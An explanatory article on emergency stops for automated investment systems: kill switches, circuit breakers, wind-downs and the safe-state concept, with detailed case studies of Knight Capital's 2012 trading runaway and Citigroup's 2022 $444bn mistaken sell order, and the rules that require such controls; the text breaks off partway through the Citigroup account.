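# Kill Switches and Trading Halts as Emergency Stops for Automated Investment Systems

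## What an emergency stop does to an automated investment system

An automated investment system is software that decides what to buy and sell and places orders in a market without a person approving each one. Banks, hedge funds, brokers and pension managers run such systems, some trading many times a second and others a few times a year. An emergency stop is any measure that quickly halts such a system or the market it trades in. For example, a broker can cut off a customer whose program is malfunctioning, an exchange can pause trading in a share that has fallen too fast, and a fund's directors can withdraw a model's permission to trade. The best-known control is the kill switch, or kill function, which immediately cancels a firm's unexecuted orders and in most designs blocks new ones.

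The name "emergency stop" is misleading because a kill switch cancels waiting orders but doesn't prevent losses on shares the system already owns. Suppose a system owns $100m of shares and has $5m of buy orders waiting at an exchange. Even if the switch works perfectly and cancels all the orders, the system still holds the $100m of shares. If the market falls by 10% that afternoon, its owner loses $10m.

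### From a forecast to a holding

Suppose the system contains a model that estimates next month's returns for a few hundred companies. On Tuesday morning its estimate for one company rises, and a second program calculates that the portfolio should hold $5m more of that company's shares. So far nothing has happened outside the firm's own computers. The system then sends an order, which is an instruction to buy or sell that the sender can still cancel. A big purchase usually goes out as many small orders, because buying everything at once would push the price up, an effect traders call market impact.

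Most orders go first to a broker, who chooses among an exchange, an outside dealer, an electronic network and the broker's own inventory, according to the SEC's *Trade Execution* (2013), a guide from the US securities regulator. Automatic checks can block an order before it trades. FIA's *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from the futures industry's trade association, places these pre-trade controls with the trader, the broker and the exchange, and all three may apply the same check. For example, a cap on order size protects the trader from errors in its own code. The broker sets another cap after reviewing the customer's risk, and the exchange sets one for everybody so that a single enormous order does not distort the price. FIA wants these checks to be the main protection. It treats the kill switch as a last resort that may be redundant where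 the checks are adequate at every level.

At the exchange, the order either matches a seller's order immediately or waits in the order book. Once it is matched, the trade executes and the order can no longer be cancelled. According to DTCC, the company that clears and settles American share trades, a clearing house then steps in between the two sides in case one cannot pay, and a depository moves the shares from one account to the other. American share trades now settle on the next business day, according to *Understanding Settlement Cycles*, a guide from FINRA, which oversees American brokers. But the buyer bears any change in price from the moment of execution. At that moment, the $5m of shares becomes part of the system's position, which is whatever it owns or owes.

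Executed trades can be undone only in limited cases. Under FINRA's *Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, senior officials can review certain trades after execution, and exchanges have their own error policies. These procedures exist for obvious mistakes, such as a price far from the market's. A trade at an ordinary price generally stands, even if a faulty program sent the order.

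### Five things a stop can act on

An emergency stop can act on new orders, waiting orders, the whole market, existing positions or the system's authority to make decisions. Each kind of stop leaves the example system, which holds $100m of shares and has $5m of buy orders waiting, in a different state.

| The stop acts on | Shares held | The $5m of waiting orders |
|---|---|---|
| New orders | $100m, rising to $105m if the waiting orders execute | Still live |
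| Waiting orders | $100m | Gone, but the system can send more unless somebody also blocks it |
| The whole market | $100m, which nobody can sell on that market for now | Cannot execute until trading resumes |
| Existing positions | Falling towards zero as buyers appear | Cancelled first, if the seller is sensible |
| The authority to decide | $100m | Still live unless a person cancels them |

Blocking new orders is the simplest of these, since the exchange only has to reject whatever arrives or close the firm's connection. It is easy to mistake for a complete stop. CME Group, which runs some of the largest American futures exchanges, warns customers in *Support from the CME Global Command Center (GCC)* that orders already in the book stay live after it closes a connection. To remove them, a firm needs a service that cancels orders automatically on disconnection, or it must use the kill switch,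 another cancellation tool or the telephone. On Cboe's futures exchange, activating the kill switch always rejects new orders, but cancelling open ones is optional, according to Cboe's *Kill Switch Control*.

The law usually focuses on cancelling waiting orders. The European rule, headed *Kill functionality*, requires a firm to be able to cancel its "unexecuted orders" and does not mention positions. Existing tools do not cancel every waiting order. Nasdaq does not cancel orders that it has already routed to other exchanges. CME Group's *Kill Switch* does not cancel orders resting in a closed market or mass quotes, which are bundles of buying and selling prices that dealers post. It blocks new orders in under a second, but cancellations can take longer, and orders can execute in the meantime. If $1m of the example's $5m in orders executes, the system finishes with $101m.

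Cancelling orders can also increase a firm's risk. If the $5m of orders had been sell orders meant to reduce an oversized holding, cancelling them would have left the firm with more risk than it had planned to carry. For this reason, FIA wants automatic cancellation on disconnection to be optional.

An exchange can instead halt trading for everyone with a circuit breaker, which triggers a trading halt when a price or index moves by a set amount. FIA distinguishes pauses of a few seconds from those of several minutes, which usually require a larger price move, such as 5% or more from the previous day's settlement price. Some exchanges allow no orders during a pause. Others let firms submit and cancel orders but don't match them, which gives a firm with a faulty program time to withdraw.

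Investors keep the same positions during a halt, even those that need attention. On 28 November 2025, a failure at CME stopped trading in US Treasury futures and many other products. Rigzone's *CME Futures Outage Disrupts Trading* reported that the timing was awkward for traders who had to roll their positions, which means swapping a contract about to expire for a later month's. They still held the expiring contracts but had temporarily lost the usual means of replacing them.

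After an emergency stop, the owner still holds the system's positions until somebody else takes them over, normally by buying them at whatever price that buyer will pay. The orderly way to dispose of them is a wind-down, a planned and gradual process that follows a decision to stop. Selling the example's $100m at $5m a day would take 20 trading days, during which the owner would still gain or lose on the unsold part as the market moved. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority expects firms whose trading could affect the country's financial stability to prepare in advance to close all or part of it in an orderly way. It set out this expectation in *Trading activity wind-down*, which it published in May 2022 and brought into effect in March 2025.

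A wind-down also requires orders, so a kill switch that blocks every order prevents the firm from closing its positions. FIA allows for a switch that lets through orders that reduce risk and blocks those that increase it. This only works if the software can distinguish the two, which is easy for a single shareholding but much harder for a portfolio of positions that offset one another.

The last thing an emergency stop can target is the system's authority to decide. A firm can leave the connection, the orders and the holdings alone and only stop the model from making decisions. FIA describes a limited version, in which a control disables a strategy after it has traded a set number of times without human intervention, until an authorised person turns it back on. Decisions still have to be made during the stop, because companies hold votes, bidders make takeover offers and lenders ask for more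 collateral, all with deadlines. Freezing a model's authority therefore means giving it to someone or something else, even if that is only a standing instruction to hold everything.

### The safe state

Whether any of these stops is enough depends on the condition in which it leaves the system. Engineers aim for a "safe state", which *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) defines as one in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". In other words, people can leave the stopped system alone without it doing further harm.

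Their classification starts from a particular combination of faults, *f*, and asks two things: is the system still in a safe state, and does it still do its job? They write the answer as a function *o(f)*:

- *o(f)* = 1 if the system is in a safe state and still does its job;
- *o(f)* = 0 if it is in a safe state but has stopped doing its job;
- *o(f)* = −1 in every other case.

A system that scores 0 is fail-safe. If a lift's cable breaks, for example, the brakes grip and hold the car in place, so the passengers are stuck but do not fall. A system that scores 1 is fail-operational if it still performs at least as well as its specification demands, and fail-degraded if it carries on below that level, like a faulty car engine that still runs at reduced speed. A system that scores −1 is fail-unsafe.

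Unlike the lift, an aircraft at cruising height is not safe when its flight controls are switched off, so designers add spare channels that take over when one fails. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) states the general condition that a system must keep working after a fault if switching it off does not immediately produce a safe state. Engineers also set a time limit, called the fault-tolerant time interval, within which the system must reach a safe state before the failure becomes critical.

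A trading desk has a safe state, which is to have no orders and no positions. A bank can leave a desk in that state for a month and lose little except the profit it might have made. The kill switch stops the orders, but someone still has to sell the positions. How urgent that is depends on what the positions are and whose money paid for them. If the owner bought the example's $100m of shares with its own money, the kill switch alone leaves it in something like a safe state. The price may fall, but the owner can hold the shares for weeks without anyone demanding a payment. If the owner put in $10m and borrowed the other $90m, a 10% fall wipes out its entire stake, and the lender will probably ask for money well before then.

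This analogy has limits. Stolte and colleagues wrote about vehicles, and the safety standard they build on counts only injury and damage to health as harm, so it leaves out financial loss. Two of their points still apply to investment systems. One comes from the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom they cite: a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it. If an autopilot shuts down cleanly while the aircraft is descending, the aircraft may still be in danger. Similarly, knowing that a server has stopped sending orders is not enough to tell whether the portfolio is safe.

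A system is fail-safe only with respect to particular faults. FIA gives the example of a firm that has a separate tool for cancelling orders when its trading program misbehaves. A major failure of the firm's own network may disable that tool too. The only technical means left of cancelling the orders is then the exchange's automatic cancellation on disconnection, if the firm signed up for it. A kill switch that passes every test against a misbehaving program may therefore still be useless if the network fails at the same time.

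Some portfolios may have no safe state like the trading desk's. A possible example is an economy-owning fund, a public fund that holds most of a country's productive capital (its companies, factories and commercial land) and pays the income to the country's citizens. No such fund exists. Suppose it had an AI manager, an AI system with delegated authority to make the fund's investment and ownership decisions, from buying and selling shares to voting on who runs the companies. Cancelling the manager's waiting orders would have little effect on the fund. The citizens would still expect their payments, the companies would still need an owner able to replace a failing board, and it is hard to see who could buy the holdings if the government wanted to sell them quickly. In these respects the fund looks more like the aircraft than the desk. Unlike the aircraft, though, many companies carry on well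 while their shareholders do nothing for months at a time.

### Four questions for every case

Past stops have ranged from halting one firm's faulty program to closing a national market. We can compare them by asking who noticed the problem, who could decide to stop, what the stop acted on, and what was left afterwards.

Sometimes a machine detects runaway trading. Nasdaq's system emails a firm when its trading passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of a limit the firm has set, and triggers the kill switch when trading exceeds it. FIA also recommends that firms continually compare their own records with the exchange's report of their trades, since a mismatch can be an early warning. These alarms help only if firms act on them quickly. The runaway trading at the American broker Knight Capital in August 2012 lasted only 45 minutes.

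Several parties can often trigger an emergency stop, and they may disagree. CME Group's *Enforcing Kill Switch* lets the trading firm, the clearing firm that guarantees its trades and the exchange each block trading. The trading firm can see a block that its clearing firm has imposed but cannot lift it, and overlapping blocks have to be lifted separately. Responsibility can be less clear inside a firm, which is presumably why the Prudential Regulation Authority (2018) expects firms engaged in algorithmic trading to assign ownership of their kill-switch controls. At Nasdaq, a firm that has triggered the switch has to telephone the exchange's trading desk before it can resume trading.

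An emergency stop acts on one or more of the five targets, which may not be what the people in charge believed they were stopping. For example, a manager who has closed a connection may sincerely report that the system is off while its orders are still trading.

An emergency stop leaves positions, along with the debts, deadlines and duties attached to them, and someone has to deal with them. In the opening example, it leaves $100m of shares and a person who must decide whether to sell.

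## Knight Capital's 45-minute runaway in August 2012

Knight Capital Group, a broker and market maker in Jersey City, New Jersey, handled about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. A market maker stands ready to buy and sell shares at prices it quotes, and Knight did so largely for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, which sent it their customers' orders. On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of Knight's programs began buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. Knight took about 45 minutes to stop it and lost more than $460m on the resulting positions.

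The most detailed account is the SEC's 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight agreed to it without admitting or denying the findings.

### An old function and a missed server

The program was an order router called SMARS. It received "parent" orders from other parts of Knight's system and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to exchanges and other trading venues. For example, if a customer wanted 1,000 shares, SMARS might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. A router like this has to keep count of the shares it has already bought so that it stops sending child orders once the parent order is filled.

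Until 2003, SMARS could handle some orders with a function called Power Peg, which used a counter to stop sending child orders once they had filled the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg that year but left the code on its servers, where an order could still activate it. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application. Nobody tested Power Peg after the move. The function could now send child orders indefinitely, but this did no harm for seven years because Knight never used it.

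The New York Stock Exchange then created a programme for individual investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012) points out that Knight had little time to prepare, since regulators had approved the programme only a month earlier. Knight wrote new code for SMARS to replace Power Peg. It reused Power Peg's old flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, to activate the new code. This was safe only if Knight removed the old function from every server.

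SMARS ran on eight servers. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few at a time, but a technician failed to copy it to one. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. On the morning of 1 August, the same flag therefore activated the new code on seven servers and Power Peg, which had no working counter, on the eighth.

Knight had a warning before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., SMARS began processing some orders meant for the early session, and an internal system started sending e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the open or used them afterwards to find the fault.

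### What happened after the open

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent child orders continuously for every parent order it received with the flag. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders had been filled, but that information never reached SMARS.

Power Peg processed 212 customer orders. The SEC found that SMARS sent millions of child orders for these, which led to 4 million executions in 154 stocks for more than 397 million shares. (The SEC's press release calls the 4 million "orders", but its order against Knight counts them as executions.) That averages nearly 19,000 executions per customer order and about 1,480 a second over the 45 minutes.

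By the end, Knight had a net long position of about $3.5bn in 80 stocks, made up of shares it didn't want. It also had a net short position of about $3.15bn in the other 74 stocks, having sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy later.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of these, it accounted for more than half the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported for Reuters that day, in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, that shares of one small company, Wizzard Software, reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

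### Why nobody stopped it

People noticed the problem almost immediately. *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown?* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced) reports that Duncan Niederauer, the New York Stock Exchange's chief executive, said the exchange contacted Knight within minutes of the open. Some Knight employees also sent alarmed messages to their managers. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), put the exchange's first call at about 9:35.

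Senior staff at Knight could see the positions building up in an account numbered 33. Among other things, this account held trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any customer order, so the surplus shares ended up there. Knight had given the account a $2m gross position limit, which adds long and short positions together instead of letting them cancel out, but had not connected the limit to anything that could block an order. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly work out where the new ones were coming from.

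The tool they were watching, PMON, showed positions only after trades had executed. It could not block orders and sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure. It did not display the limits, so anyone watching had to remember that account 33 had a $2m limit. PMON also lagged in heavy trading, and some of its figures were wrong on 1 August.

SMARS itself had one relevant safeguard, a rule that an order's price could be no more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market. That limit still allowed a great deal of damage, and it did not cover orders that Knight received before the open for the exchange's opening auction, including the 212 orders.

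Knight had the technical ability to build an automatic shutdown for SMARS but had not done so. One of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they breached a limit on profits and losses.

Disconnecting the router would still have worked, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do it. Its technology staff instead tried to find the fault while the system went on trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This was understandable, since undoing a recent change is often the quickest repair, but it made things worse. Those servers also held the old Power Peg code, and incoming orders carrying the flag now activated it there too. The SEC does not say when this happened or how much it added to the loss.

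Removing software helps only if the staff have diagnosed the fault correctly. Cutting SMARS off from the market would have stopped new orders whatever the cause, and Knight's staff could have looked for the bug afterwards.

David Lauer, who had recently worked as a trader at a high-speed firm, told Silver-Greenberg and colleagues that a delay of even a minute or two would have surprised him. One possible explanation is that market makers cannot leave the market as freely as other traders. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) quoted Bernard Donefer, a professor of financial information systems, as saying that market makers "are required to stay in the market". This might explain some hesitation, but I don't think it explains much.

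 The duty has an exception for major errors, and Knight did tell its clients that same day to send their orders elsewhere.

Accounts differ on who ended the trading. According to the SEC, Knight stopped the orders. According to the Wall Street Journal's sources, the exchange had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off", which suggests that the exchange may have made the decision.

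### Exposure per minute

A short calculation shows how much the delay mattered. Adding the long and short positions gives about $6.65bn, which Knight built up in 45 minutes:

- $6.65bn ÷ 45 minutes ≈ $148m a minute, or about $2.5m a second;
- time to reach a limit = the limit ÷ the rate, so $2m ÷ $2.5m a second ≈ 0.8 seconds.

If Knight's positions had grown at an even pace, an enforced $2m limit would have stopped the router in under a second. Without enforcement, the positions would have taken about two and a half minutes to exceed the $365m of cash that Knight held at the end of June.

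The final loss of about $460m was 6.9% of the gross position. The table applies that percentage to earlier stopping times.

| Trading stops after | Unwanted positions | Loss at 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds (the $2m limit) | $2m | $0.14m |
| 1 minute | $148m | $10m |
| 5 minutes (about when the exchange first called) | $740m | $51m |
| 30 minutes | $4.4bn | $307m |
| 45 minutes | $6.65bn | $460m |

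These figures are rough because the pace was uneven. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported that total volume on the New York Stock Exchange was 12% above its recent average in the first minute and 116% above it by the third, and peaked at six times the normal level at 9:58. Knight's positions therefore probably grew slowly at first, and a stop at 9:35 might have cost much less than $51m. The conclusion about the $2m limit hardly changes, because even if the router had started at a tenth of its average pace, it would have reached the limit in about eight seconds, before anyone could have made a phone call.

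A dollar limit also has to include orders that have not yet executed. At 1,480 trades a second, many more orders can execute after a position reaches its limit but before the block takes effect. Knight's position limits for some trading groups did not include outstanding orders.

A better check would have compared the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. The SEC gave this as an example of a control Knight lacked. If a customer has asked for 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further child order is wrong, however small. This check doesn't require estimating how much the firm can afford to lose.

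The market's fall that day can account for little of Knight's loss, and the most likely source of the rest is Knight's own market impact. Its long and short positions nearly offset each other, leaving a net long position of only about $350m. The S&P 500 fell 0.3%, which would have cost roughly $1m on a net position of that size. Knight's purchases, however, pushed prices up, and it then had to sell at lower prices, as Popper (2012) explained in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*. The reverse would apply to the shares it had sold short.

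### Getting rid of the positions

When the orders stopped, Knight still had billions of dollars of unwanted positions. It first hoped to have the trades cancelled, but the New York Stock Exchange agreed to cancel trades in only six stocks, and only those at prices at least 30% away from the opening price. Circuit breakers had briefly paused trading in five stocks, but most of the 154 affected stocks never moved far enough to trigger one.

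Knight later asked the SEC for an exemption that would have let it undo more of the trades, and the SEC refused. "This was an error, by any definition this was an error," Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, said in response, according to an Associated Press report in Lincoln Daily News (2012). It was an error, but cancelling the trades would have moved part of Knight's loss to the people on the other side, some of whom had acted in good faith on the prices they saw. In a statement summarised in CMS's *SEC* (2012), SEC chair Mary Schapiro defended the existing rules because they gave the market certainty about which trades would stand.

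Knight therefore had to reduce its position by trading. It held about $7bn of stocks at one point and cut this to about $4.6bn by the end of the day, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in Business Standard's *Knight Capital held $7 bn of stocks due to glitch* (2012). It could not wait for better prices because brokers must hold capital against the securities they own, and the Journal's sources said Knight could not have opened the next morning with a position this large.

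Goldman Sachs bought what remained of Knight's erroneous position. Knight's executives did not want to sell it on the open market, so they waited until trading closed at 4 p.m. and then looked for a firm to take it all in one block. *All Eyes On Knight Capital Group Inc. (NYSE:KCG) Now After Recent Turmoil* (2012) relays this account from CNBC's unnamed sources. The New York Times, Bloomberg and Reuters also reported Goldman's role. In its 2 August statement, Knight said only that it had "traded out of its entire erroneous trade position", and the SEC's order does not name a buyer. The evidence for the sale to Goldman comes from anonymous sources, but there are enough separate reports that there is little reason to doubt it.

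The size of the discount is less certain. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues wrote that Goldman bought "at a discount", and Reuters' *Getco Wins Knight With $2 Billion Sweetened Offer* (2012) called the discount large, but neither gave a percentage. CNBC reported that Goldman charged Knight $440m for the transaction. Knight's first estimate of its entire loss was also $440m, so CNBC's figure would mean that Knight lost nothing on the roughly $2.4bn of positions it had closed earlier in the day. If the whole $440m fell on the $4.6bn block, the discount was about 9.6%, but the true figure was probably lower.

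Selling the positions in a day was expensive, but Knight could do it because a bank was willing to take them and they were small compared with the stock market, unlike the holdings of a fund that owns much of the economy.

### Rescue and merger

The sale removed the positions but left Knight short of money. The loss exceeded both its cash and its second-quarter revenue of $289m. Its shares fell 75% in two days, to $2.58.

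Knight's customers were leaving too. TD Ameritrade and Scottrade sent their orders elsewhere and returned on Friday 3 August, according to Goff (2012), in *Knight rescued after $400M cash infusion from clients*. Vanguard and Fidelity were still staying away that day, and E*Trade came back on the Monday. Popper named UBS, Citibank and Citadel as the other major firms in the business. Large brokers could switch to them easily, but a consultant quoted by Popper thought smaller ones might struggle to replace Knight straight away.

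Short-term financing kept Knight open until the weekend. Knight then turned down a $500m loan from Citadel, a competitor, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, and accepted $400m from a group led by the investment bank Jefferies. The group included TD Ameritrade and Stifel, which were customers, and Getco, another electronic trading firm. In return the investors received preferred shares convertible at $1.50 each into about 267 million ordinary shares, or 73% of the company. Selling that much of a company usually needs shareholders' approval, but the New York Stock Exchange waived the requirement because Knight's survival was at stake.

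In its quarterly filing, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012), Knight acknowledged that there had been "substantial doubt" about whether it could continue, and said that its brokerage subsidiaries had met their capital requirements at all times. The SEC later wrote of "significant net capital problems", which is hard to reconcile with Knight's account.

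In October, Knight Capital Group (2012) raised its estimate of the loss to $461.1m, of which $457.6m was trading losses and the rest professional fees. Much of its business had returned by then. The value of its market-making trades was 55% higher in September than in August, but 29% lower than a year earlier, according to The Trade's *Knight Capital's algo trading unit rebounds after loss* (2012).

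In December 2012 Knight agreed to a takeover by Getco, which beat a rival bid from Virtu Financial. Reuters valued the deal at about $2bn, while City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* later put it at $1.4bn. The two firms combined as KCG Holdings on 1 July 2013, and Joyce resigned two days later.

### What the market access rule already required

American law already required controls that could have prevented most of this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar venue, whether they are trading for customers or for themselves. Brokers had to comply with its first requirements from 14 July 2011 and with the rest from 30 November 2011, eight months before Knight's failure.

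The table sets the rule's main requirements beside the breaches that the SEC found.

| The rule requires | The SEC's finding about Knight |
|---|---|
| Controls that block orders exceeding a pre-set credit or capital limit | Knight had no firm-wide capital limit linked to its orders and relied on PMON, which could not block them |
| Controls that block erroneous orders, including duplicates and those of abnormal price or size | SMARS, the last point before the market, had no adequate controls of this kind |
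| A documented system for managing the risks of market access | Knight lacked adequate procedures for installing code, handling unused code and responding to incidents, and its written description of its controls was incomplete |
| A review of the controls at least once a year | The reviews did not consider whether SMARS might malfunction |
| An annual certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply |

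Knight's compliance department assessed the firm's controls before the rule's first deadline and concluded that they were good enough. But staff mostly listed the controls that Knight already had and confirmed that they worked as intended. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself failed, so they never discovered that no control would stop it.

Knight had an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used data from a weekend test to generate real price quotes on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The accident should have prompted Knight to check whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders, but it only changed the system responsible and added an item to a checklist.

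The SEC thought that ordinary precautions could have prevented the August failure. A second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. Someone assigned to read the "Power Peg disabled" e-mails would have had almost an hour and a half to investigate. A test in 2005 could have revealed the missing counter.

The SEC also found that Knight had broken short-selling rules. Many of the runaway orders were short sales, but Knight had marked them as ordinary sales and had not arranged to borrow the shares. These breaches followed from the original fault, since a program selling by mistake will not have checked whether it can borrow the stock.

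In the SEC's first case under the market access rule, Knight paid a $12m penalty and agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls. The penalty was less than 3% of the firm's loss from the error, so it probably added little to Knight's incentive to avoid a repeat.

Other firms later made similar mistakes. In August 2013, Goldman Sachs sent about 16,000 mispriced options orders in under an hour after introducing new trading software, and it paid $7m to settle a case under the same rule (SEC, 2015). FINRA's *Market Access Rule* lists failings that its examiners still find, such as limits that are unreasonable for a firm's business and separate risk systems that nobody considers together.

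The market access rule focuses on blocking bad orders before they reach the market and does not mention a kill switch, whereas later European rules explicitly require one. According to Markets Media's *SEC Addresses Market Technology*, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago said after Knight's failure that a kill switch could have reduced the loss, as could limits on order rates, positions and losses. By late September 2012, the four biggest American stock exchanges had said they were ready to introduce their own kill switches, which would cut off a member whose trading exceeded a set limit.

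## Mandatory kill functions and Citigroup's mistaken sell order of May 2022

After Knight's failure, American exchanges offered kill switches to their members. The European Union made them compulsory for every investment firm that trades by algorithm. The requirement is in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which sets detailed rules under MiFID II, the EU's main law on trading in financial markets.

### What a firm must be able to cancel

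Article 12 of the EU's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2016) requires a firm to have an emergency means of immediately cancelling any or all of its unexecuted orders, on one exchange or on every trading venue it uses. This covers orders from individual traders, whole desks and, where relevant, clients. After leaving the EU, Britain kept the same text in its own law as *Article 12 Kill functionality*.

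A switch that can only cancel everything would not satisfy the rule. If a bank runs 40 algorithms and one malfunctions, cancelling every order would stop it but would also remove the orders of the other 39, some of which may be reducing the bank's risk. To cancel only the faulty algorithm's orders, the bank has to know which ones they are, so Article 12 also requires a firm to identify the algorithm, and the trader, desk or client, responsible for each order. Such a record would have helped Knight's staff trace the positions in account 33.

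In *Kill functionality* (2017), the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, explained that a firm with several trading systems can comply with the rule by combining switches with written procedures and does not need one piece of software. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw all the firm's orders, or any subset of them, immediately. Compliance therefore depends partly on staffing. If a firm needs five people to operate five switches, its kill function works only when all five can be reached.

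The regulation requires compliance staff either to have direct access to the kill function or to be able to contact someone who does at all times. Once a year, the firm must also test whether its systems and controls, including the kill function, can handle twice the highest message traffic of the previous six months. This matters because a kill function that works when traffic is light may fail when a malfunctioning program is flooding the same connection with orders.

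Other articles are meant to stop bad orders before anyone needs the kill function. A firm must automatically block orders whose price, value or volume falls outside set limits, and must cap the number of messages it sends. Staff must monitor trading in real time, with systems that raise an alert within five seconds of a problem.

### Who else can stop the trading

A separate regulation, 2017/584, requires trading venues to have a kill function of their own. The British version is in the handbook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British markets. *Article 18 Prevention of disorderly trading conditions* requires a venue to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders when the member asks because it cannot delete them itself for technical reasons, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after the venue or the regulator has suspended the member.

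Several parties can therefore stop a firm's trading.

| Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|
| The firm | Cancel any or all of its own unexecuted orders |
| A broker that lends a client its connection | Block or cancel the client's orders, or stop them altogether |
| The trading venue | Suspend the firm's access and cancel its orders |
| The clearing member that guarantees the trades | Ask the venue to suspend the firm |
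| The clearing house | Ask the venue to suspend the firm, if the clearing house's rules provide for it |
| The regulator | Ask the venue to suspend the firm, after which the venue can cancel its orders |

Read literally, the regulation lets a clearing member request a suspension but does not list a suspension made at that request as a ground for cancelling orders. The venue might therefore have to start its own suspension before removing the orders already in its book.

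It helps that these parties are independent of one another, because the fault that causes the bad orders may also disable the firm's own means of cancelling them. The firm may not realise it is causing the trouble, or it may hesitate because stopping will cost it money. A clearing member has an incentive to stop the orders, since it may have to pay if the firm cannot.

However, outsiders usually know less than the firm does. An exchange sees the orders that reach it, but not those waiting inside the firm or going to other exchanges. It also has to consider that the firm may be trading heavily on purpose.

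The American market access rule, which Knight broke, puts more weight on prevention. Each year, an American broker's chief executive certifies the controls, while a European firm's risk managers write a validation report that senior management must approve and any internal auditors must check.

### $58m becomes $444bn

On 2 May 2022, a mistaken sell order tested the British versions of these rules. It was entered by a London trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's international broker-dealer. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstruct the morning's events. The PRA is the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the safety of British banks and large investment firms.

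It was a public holiday in Britain, but many European exchanges were open. A client had asked to sell 24,800 futures contracts on the MSCI World Index, which tracks share prices worldwide. Taking the other side would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so the trader set out to hedge part of the risk by selling shares, starting with a $58m basket of continental European shares.

The tool for working out the contents of such a basket was unavailable, so at 08:54 the trader entered the sale directly into the order-entry system. That system had separate boxes for the basket's dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created orders to sell shares in 349 companies for a total of $444bn, more than 7,600 times the intended amount.

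The trader checked the size before continuing, but looked at only one field, which showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's closing price. The external feed that supplied this price was down and the system used −1 instead, so the field displayed −58,000,000, which looked correct. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

### The warnings and the blocks

At 08:56 the system displayed a pop-up containing 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader can override. The trader could cancel everything or override the soft blocks, and chose to override them without reading the list.

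One of the soft warnings was meant to catch this mistake by flagging any basket worth more than $100m in total. It appeared at the bottom of the list, but the system lacked the market data to calculate the total, so it displayed only a message that the figure could not be found. Missing data had also spoiled the trader's own check.

The hard blocks removed every individual order worth more than $2bn or covering more than 200 million shares. Another pop-up then showed the value of the remaining orders, about $196bn, and the trader clicked "OK" to give final confirmation.

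The remaining orders went to Citigroup's electronic trading system, which passed most of them to a volume-weighted average price (VWAP) algorithm. This kind of algorithm trades a large order in small pieces over the day, following the market's usual pattern of volume.

The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Number of stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444bn |
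| Removed by hard blocks | 58 | $248bn |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| Sent to the VWAP algorithm | 284 | $189bn |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163bn |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

The hard blocks stopped the most orders by value. The VWAP algorithm probably did more to limit the loss, although Citigroup used it to get better prices and not as a safety device. After the hard blocks, $189bn of orders still reached the algorithm, which had sold less than 1% of this amount when the trader cancelled the rest. By then, other controls had suspended most of the orders, many for sending messages too quickly.

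Citigroup's mistaken order was close to the ideal case for cancelling orders, because nearly all of it was still waiting to be executed. At Knight, by contrast, a kill function used after 45 minutes would not have reduced the $6.65bn of positions the firm had already built up.

### Fourteen minutes

The first orders reached the trading system at 08:56:40. Within six seconds it had generated 284 alerts, one for each order, because every order was worth more than $25m. The alerts did not block the orders. They went to a screen that a specialist team normally watched, but the team was on scheduled leave and had handed over to another desk at 08:48, six minutes before the mistake.

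The replacement desk mainly handled orders from outside clients. As European markets fell, its staff called other trading desks and read newswires to find out why, while also answering clients' questions. They did not connect the fall with the alerts on their own system.

A third team monitored all of the firm's electronic trading for signs of disorder, but its software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about orders suspended for excessive messages. The team e-mailed the replacement desk at 09:31, received no reply, and followed up four hours later.

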